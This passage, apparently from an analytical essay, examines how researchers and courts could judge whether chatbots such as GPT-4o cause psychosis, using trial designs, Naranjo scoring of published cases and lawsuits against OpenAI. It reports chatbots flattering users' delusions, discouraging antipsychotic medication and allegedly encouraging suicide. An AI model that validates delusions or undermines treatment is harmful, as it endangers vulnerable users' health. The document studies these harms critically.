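Frequent updates make old evidence obsolete, but they also give researchers comparisons that those studying cigarettes never had. These comparisons are possible because the date of an update, like the date of a shutdown, does not depend on any one user's state of mind.

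A/B tests before a release give the cleanest comparisons, because the company randomly assigns versions to people using the product in their ordinary lives. OpenAI tested HH this way, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. This was in effect a randomised trial of a sycophantic chatbot, but the results OpenAI has described concern ratings, preferences and use, not health.

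Such a test could be large enough to study psychosis. Suppose a company with 500 million weekly users gave each of two versions to 1% of them for two weeks. At the pooled rate, about 51 of the 5 million people in each group would have a first episode in that time. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of roughly two-thirds, provided researchers could find out who had become ill. Researchers would have to follow both groups for longer to detect illness that developed later, even if the groups went back to the same version.

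Signs of illness in the conversations are much more common. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, each group would contain about 3,500 such users, and the test could detect a change of about 7%. However, an agreeable version may encourage people to say more about delusions they already have, so a higher count might not mean more illness. A company could also ask a random sample of both groups, outside the chat, the same short questions about sleep, mood and unusual beliefs. The company would be running the test anyway, so measuring harm would expose nobody to extra risk.

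Companies also release some features in stages. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated), paying users received the expanded memory almost two months before free users received a lighter form of it. Comparing those two groups would be risky because people choose whether to pay. But Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reports that paying users in the UK and the European Economic Area did not get it at first. Suppose signs of psychosis rose from 7 to 9 per 10,000 paying users in the US that spring, and from 7 to 8 in the UK. The April update reached both countries, so the extra 1 per 10,000 in the US would be an estimate of memory's effect. The estimate would apply only to memory in a sycophantic model, because memory might do less harm in a model that disagreed more.

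Forced switches between models are hard to use as evidence. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Users who then went back to GPT-4o did so by choice. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take breaks that month, so any later improvement in users' mental health could be due to the reminders or the new model. By the time OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, and they were probably unusually attached to it. Researchers studying that switch could learn a good deal about those users, but very little about people who had used GPT-4o because it was the default.

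Researchers could also compare patients with themselves. For people whose symptoms worsened at a known date, they would identify which version each was using that week. If a version was in use for 20% of the months studied and had no effect, about 20% of the dates when symptoms worsened should fall in those months, after allowing for changes in how much each person used the chatbot. Lasting traits such as a family history of psychosis could not bias the comparison, because they are the same in every month. The method needs accurate dates, and the records of the prodrome show that these are often unavailable for a first episode. It would work better for relapses in patients who already see a clinician regularly.

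### Who holds the data

All these designs need to combine information about versions, which companies have, with information about health, which they mostly lack.

| Data | Holder | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's model, settings and memory by date | Company | Release notes and announcements |
| Who received an update early or took part in an A/B test | Company | Occasional details in company posts and the press |
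| Conversations | Company and user | Copies that users choose to share |
| How often each version replies badly | Company | Summary percentages, and outsiders' own tests |
| Retired models | Company | Access for software developers, while it lasts |
| Dates of symptoms, admissions and deaths | Health services and registries | Medical records, with ethical approval |

Release notes are a poor substitute for a log of versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had said too little in its release notes about changes to GPT-4o, and promised to describe even subtle updates in future. Access to a retired model is an imperfect substitute too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would remain available to developers, but a researcher who uses it this way lacks the user's memories and some of ChatGPT's settings. It also says that old conversations continue with a newer model,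 so a single chat history can contain replies from several versions, and a researcher who reads it needs to know where each one begins.

OpenAI has published some comparisons between versions, but only as summaries. In October 2025 it reported that its latest update produced 65% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations in actual use than the August version of GPT-5. In an automated test on deliberately hard conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August version to 92% for the update. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. None of these comparisons shows whether fewer users became ill.

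The studies described so far do not link a log of chatbot versions to medical outcomes. The planned UCSF and Stanford study of patients' chat logs would come closest. Linking versions to outcomes for a whole population would mean matching chatbot accounts to health records, which many users would reasonably refuse. In a smaller study, researchers could ask consenting patients for their account's version history but not their conversations. That history would be enough to test whether relapses follow particular updates.

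### How long the evidence lasts

Shen and colleagues sent their psychotic messages to ChatGPT in August 2025 and published the results on 25 March 2026. By then OpenAI had retired both GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ordinary accounts. According to Psychiatric News Alert, the researchers think peer-reviewed work cannot assess the current state of such a product. Performance can also change under the same model name. Two versions of GPT-5 less than two months apart scored 27% and 92% in OpenAI's automated test. The later version dates from 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

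The same was true of Hill's nickel refinery. The deaths of the 1930s were excellent evidence about the process used before 1923, and men who had worked under it still needed to know the danger. But those deaths did not show how dangerous the refinery was for a new recruit. Evidence that GPT-4o harmed people would still be valid after the model was retired, but it would not show that the next model harms them.

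| Consideration | What survives an update | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The relative risk for past users | The relative risk for current users |
| Consistency | An effect that recurs in several unlike versions | An effect seen only in one version |
| Specificity | Controls such as video games | Which version stands out |
| Temporality | The order of events in past cases | Whether new cases began after the new version |
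| Biological gradient | The effect of lost sleep | The effect of each extra message |
| Plausibility | How people respond to agreement | How often the chatbot agrees |
| Coherence | Trends up to the update | Trends after it |
| Experiment | The effect of a measured trait, such as warmth | The effect of a named product |
| Analogy | Nearly everything | Little |

Changes between versions and users weaken the argument from analogy least, because it doesn't depend on the details of any version. For the same reason, analogy is weak evidence about every version. The changes most weaken evidence from the strength of association. Updates can help in judging consistency. If the same excess of illness followed the use of several versions with different training and conversational styles, a fault in one version could not explain it. Either something common to all chatbots would be causing harm, or the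 same confounding would be affecting every study.

Because each update changes the exposure, temporality requires that a person used the suspected version of ChatGPT, not just any version, before falling ill. If someone's delusions began in February 2025, the March and April updates cannot have started them, although either could have made them worse.

The evidence that lasts longest concerns people or traits, because neither depends on a product's name. Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic replies make people surer that they are right should apply to any chatbot that is equally sycophantic. To apply such a finding to a new version, someone has to measure the trait again, which takes days instead of years. In Moore and colleagues' tests on real conversations, delusional behaviours appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Suppose a future study found that heavy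 use of GPT-4o doubled the risk of psychosis, and that the excess risk is proportional to this rate. Then:

*relative risk for GPT-5.4 = 1 + (2 − 1) × 15.6 ÷ 50.3 ≈ 1.3*

This estimate is provisional because the two models differ in other ways and people might use one for longer than the other. Effects also don't always grow in proportion to a trait. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, attachment peaked at moderate warmth. The estimate is most reliable within the range that researchers have tested on people. A trial of chatbots that endorse between 15% and 50% of delusional messages would be a fair guide to a new version that endorses 30%, but a poor guide to one that endorses 80%.

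## Cause in a single person and in court

A relative risk of 1.3 describes a group. Suppose 130 heavy users of a chatbot develop psychosis in a year, and 100 of them would have done so without using it. The chatbot caused 30 of the cases, but the relative risk does not identify which 30. Hill's considerations have the same limit, because he wrote them to decide whether an exposure can cause an illness (general causation). Doctors and juries often have to decide whether the exposure caused one particular person's illness (individual causation).

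The relative risk does give a starting probability for a patient about whom nobody knows anything else:

*probability that the chatbot caused the illness = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk*

The probability that the exposure caused a given patient's illness is 23% for a relative risk of 1.3, 50% for 2 and 67% for 3. If chatbots raised the risk of a first episode by 10%, they would cause thousands of illnesses a year worldwide, but the probability that they caused any one patient's illness would be only 9%.

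The formula can give too low a figure because it counts only people who would otherwise have stayed well all year. By Rothman and Greenland's definition, a chatbot is also a cause if it makes an illness begin earlier. If it made the illness begin earlier in 50 of the 100 people who would have become ill that year anyway, it caused those 50 illnesses as well as the 30 extra ones. That is 80 of the 130 illnesses, or 62%, although the relative risk for the year is still 1.3.

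### Stopping and restarting a suspected cause

To judge whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms, doctors can stop the drug to see whether the symptoms fade (dechallenge) and sometimes restart it to see whether they return (rechallenge). This compares the same patient on and off the drug, so lasting traits cannot explain the difference.

The method works well for a rash that appears within days of starting a new medicine and clears within days of stopping it. It works less well for psychosis, which can fade or return by itself and which doctors usually treat immediately. A delusion may also outlast its cause, so delusions that persist after a patient stops using a chatbot do not show that the chatbot was harmless. No doctor could ethically have a patient resume using a chatbot that had encouraged their delusions, but patients may do so on their own.

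The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden assesses reports of suspected side effects from many countries. According to its *Clinical assessment*, UMC uses Hill's considerations for a series of reports and the WHO-UMC system for a single report. In that system, an assessor judges the drug's role to be certain, probable, possible or unlikely, with two other categories for reports that contain too little information. "Possible" means that the timing is reasonable but that a disease or another drug could also explain the event.

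Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a more mechanical method in 1981. LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and liver injury, reproduces its ten questions and the rules for answering them. Each answer scores between −1 and 2 points. The drug counts as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

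### Scoring the case of Ms. A

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe "Ms. A", the woman who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She was 26, worked in medicine, understood how language models work and had never had psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

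She kept asking GPT-4o for information through another sleepless night. It replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions resolved there, then returned three months after she went home.

| | First episode | In hospital | Second episode |
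|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged her belief | Use not reported | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Reduced | Taking it again |
| Sleep | Almost none | Sleeping drug when needed | Little, because of air travel |
| Antipsychotic | None | Several tried, one helped | Stopped |

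Her history looks like a dechallenge followed by a rechallenge, but so many things changed at the same time that their effects can't be separated. The table below applies Naranjo's questions to the chatbot and gives a strict and a generous answer to each.

| Question | Strict | Generous | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports exist? | 0 | +1 | The published cases have other possible causes |
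| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | 0 | +2 | The idea about her brother may have come before her first message |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | 0 | +1 | She also received antipsychotics |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | 0 | +2 | The stimulant and sleep loss also returned, without an antipsychotic |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | −1 | Stimulant, lost sleep, possible bipolar disorder |
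| Did it return with a placebo? | 0 | 0 | Nobody tried one |
| Did a test find a toxic level in the blood? | 0 | 0 | The question does not apply |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | 0 | +1 | Longer conversations also meant less sleep |
| Had she reacted this way before? | 0 | 0 | She had not used chatbots before |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 | +1 | None, since clinicians saw the psychosis |
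| **Total** | **0 (doubtful)** | **7 (probable)** | |

The strict answers on stopping and resuming are closer to the scale's own rules. Under LiverTox's instructions, improvement that follows treatment of the underlying disease earns no point, and a return of symptoms earns two points only if it was "unequivocal" and followed a similar dose. The strict answer on timing seems too harsh, because Ms. A became convinced only as the conversation went on. Giving the chatbot the two points for timing brings the total to 2, which is rated "possible". The WHO-UMC system would give the same rating.

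Her stimulant scores 3 points on the same scale on a strict reading and 6 on a generous one. Psychosis is a recognised side effect of the drug, and she was already taking it when she fell ill. LiverTox says that assessors usually score each suspect separately and treat the one with the highest score as the cause. By that method, the cause would be the stimulant on the strict reading and the chatbot on the generous one. But if the episode needed the stimulant, the sleepless nights and the encouragement together, all three would be component causes, and neither answer would make sense. LiverTox does advise considering such interactions, but the score does not account for them.

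Pierre and colleagues think the second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, because the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The second episode shows that Ms. A could become psychotic without an agreeable chatbot, but not that she would have done so the first time. One episode may make another more likely, and the belief that came back was the one GPT-4o had helped her develop.

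They also conclude from the chat logs that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. The logs are good evidence that GPT-4o shaped what she believed, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it.

Assessors may also disagree about much simpler cases. Three members of Naranjo's team agreed fairly well when they scored 63 cases (kappa 0.64 to 0.71). But two reviewers who applied the scale to 225 suspected cases of liver injury from drugs agreed on only 45% (kappa 0.17).

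### Patients whose illness came first

Cause in one person can be easier to judge when the claim is narrower. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed antipsychotic tablets before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot therefore cannot have caused the onset of his psychosis, and it would lose a point for timing on Naranjo's scale.

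Noah may have caused the patient's treatment to fail. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection, and he agreed to use chatbots only briefly and under supervision. Over about three months his delusions weakened. His medication and his chatbot use changed at the same time, but the injection works regardless of a chatbot's advice, so his improvement fits the theory that missed doses were the problem. He might have missed doses without Noah, since he raised the doubts about the drug himself. A blood test before the switch could have shown whether he was taking the tablets. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the case a "scenario" and a "vignette", so they may have simplified it for teaching.

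In the London case that Shah and Morrin describe, the man had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours over six nights. The transcript he gave them begins after he took the drugs. GPT-4o sometimes urged caution, for example by telling him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and the chatbot's contribution speculative.

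His refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department is the effect most plausibly caused by the chatbot, because he cited its advice. He accepted olanzapine after doctors detained him and restricted his use of ChatGPT, which supports this explanation. But he refused the drug again during a later hospital stay, when he was hardly using chatbots, which counts against it. He continued to recover without the drug.

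*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids and believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI. His father said he had hardly slept because he was working longer and longer hours with it. AI was the subject of his delusion and may also have worsened his illness by keeping him from sleeping. He left hospital the next day, so there was no chance to observe whether he improved without AI (dechallenge).

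### General and specific causation in US courts

American courts make the same distinction, though lawyers call individual causation "specific causation". A person who sues over a toxic exposure usually has to show that both kinds of causation are more likely than not.

Judges decide which experts a jury may hear. In federal courts, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied them reliably. California's state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, screen experts in a similar way.

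The Supreme Court set out the modern federal approach in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug for morning sickness. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that statistical evidence had to show more than a doubling of the risk, since only then would the drug be more likely than not to have caused a given child's birth defect. Hill had used a drug for morning sickness as his example of when relatively slight evidence is enough to act. His view is compatible with the ruling, because he was discussing whether to restrict a drug, not whether its maker should pay. Like the formula above, though, the court's rule misses people whose illness would have happened anyway but began earlier because of the exposure.

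Experts often use Hill's considerations to argue for general causation, and courts accept the method but examine how the expert used it. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed an expert to testify that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia, although the epidemiological studies were too small to settle the matter. In 2017 another federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a statistician who linked the antidepressant Zoloft to heart defects, because he had applied his methods inconsistently. An expert on chatbots and psychosis would face a harder task than either because there is no relative risk to start from. The trials show that sycophantic replies make people surer of themselves in a quarrel, and a judge might well find that too weak a basis for concluding that chatbots can cause psychosis.

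In *Etherton v. Auto-Owners Insurance* (2016), a car-crash injury case, an appeals court accepted a three-step argument for specific causation. The expert asked whether the crash could have caused the injury, whether the timing fit, and whether another explanation was more likely. Ms. A's case would be weakest at the third step.

She might not have to rule out the other causes, however. Under California's "substantial factor" test, a cause must have contributed more than trivially to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. It does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. This is close to Rothman and Greenland's idea of a component cause. A stimulant and a sleepless night lower the chatbot's score on Naranjo's scale, but in court they would help the defence only if they would have caused the same harm without the chatbot, or if the chatbot's contribution was trivial.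 Vulnerability is not in itself a defence, because the law generally allows an unusually fragile person to recover damages.

Claims about suicide may depend less on epidemiology. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text message and telephone, to kill himself. The court relied on what she had said and how he had responded. Chat logs could provide the same kind of evidence, for example if a user was about to tell a parent about their suicidal thoughts and the chatbot talked them out of it. The logs could also help a company if they showed that the chatbot had repeatedly told the user to seek help from other people.

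### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

The first well-known suit was against Character.AI, over the death of the 14-year-old user. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and no jury did either, because Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

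In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought a similar suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". In its answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both statements are true, they weaken the claim that ChatGPT started his crisis, but ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death.

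Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, Fortune (2025) reported. In December the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). Another plaintiff, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

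In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

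A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability, a rule that can make a company pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects in a product. The families have to prove causation either way.

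The son's estate has also sued OpenAI in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that suit while the state cases continue. The Daily Journal reports that one reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that knowledge may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The decision was procedural, and none of the rulings described here found that a chatbot caused anyone's illness or death.

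### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are one set of allegations, not eight independent findings.

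The states mainly allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by making unfounded claims of safety. They may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT made any particular resident ill. Such a win would show that OpenAI misled people, but not that ChatGPT harmed their mental health.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no system can be perfect" but that many other AI products lack such protections. OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures describe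 typical users and are weak evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes.

OpenAI has used a different defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company could win with this defence even if its chatbot had contributed to the harm.

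### Experts in the social media cases

The litigation over social media addiction is further along than the chatbot cases and shows how a court might treat experts on chatbots. In 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, allowed most of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation to testify. She found their methods sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony, which does not mean she agreed with their conclusions. Jury selection for a second test case in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap, began in October 2026 (Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*).

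This is somewhat encouraging for the families suing OpenAI, but experts on chatbots and psychosis have much less research to draw on than experts on social media.

Screening also matters because jurors may arrive with firm opinions. When a federal court chose a jury for a trial of Meta in August 2026, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*. That month Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction. A settlement of that size shows that Meta thought a trial was risky, but it is not a finding about cause.

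### Adverse-event reports for chatbots

Courts take years to decide one person's case. Drug regulators can notice a problem faster because they collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies without requiring proof. The Human Line Project's web form is one of the nearest equivalents for chatbots. An official version could collect the details that published cases often lack.

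| What the report would record | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and memory settings | Whether cases follow a particular update |
| Dates of first symptoms and of first heavy use | Which came first |
| Sleep, drugs and changes in medication | Other possible causes |
| What happened when use stopped or resumed, and what else changed | Dechallenge and rechallenge |
| Chat logs, if the patient agrees | Whether the user or the chatbot introduced the belief |
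| A code for each patient | Whether a press story, a lawsuit and a case report describe the same person |

Drug safety analysts look for harms that feature unusually often in the reports on one product:

*proportional reporting ratio = share of the product's reports that mention the harm ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it*

Suppose 60 of 400 reports on one chatbot mention delusions (15%), compared with 90 of 1,800 reports on all the others (5%). The ratio of the two percentages is 3, and analysts commonly investigate a ratio of 2 or more. The calculation does not require the number of users, which companies may not disclose. But a well-publicised lawsuit about delusions involving that chatbot would also raise the ratio.

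Such reports are best at detecting harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear. The case of the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide is a good example, because hardly anyone suffers bromide poisoning by coincidence. UMC typically needs more than one report before it identifies a signal, but a single case like his would justify checking what a chatbot tells people about salt.

Reports are much worse at detecting a modest increase in a common illness. Among 900 million users, about 240,000 first episodes of psychosis would be expected each year even without chatbots. If people reported 1% of them, regulators would receive 2,400 reports. A real 10% increase in risk would add 240 reports, while a news story that raised the reporting rate from 1% to 1.5% would add 1,200.

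A sudden change after an update would be easier to interpret. If reports of delusions tripled in the week after a company released a new version, and only among people who had received it, publicity would be an unlikely explanation. The company could then restore the old version while it investigated.
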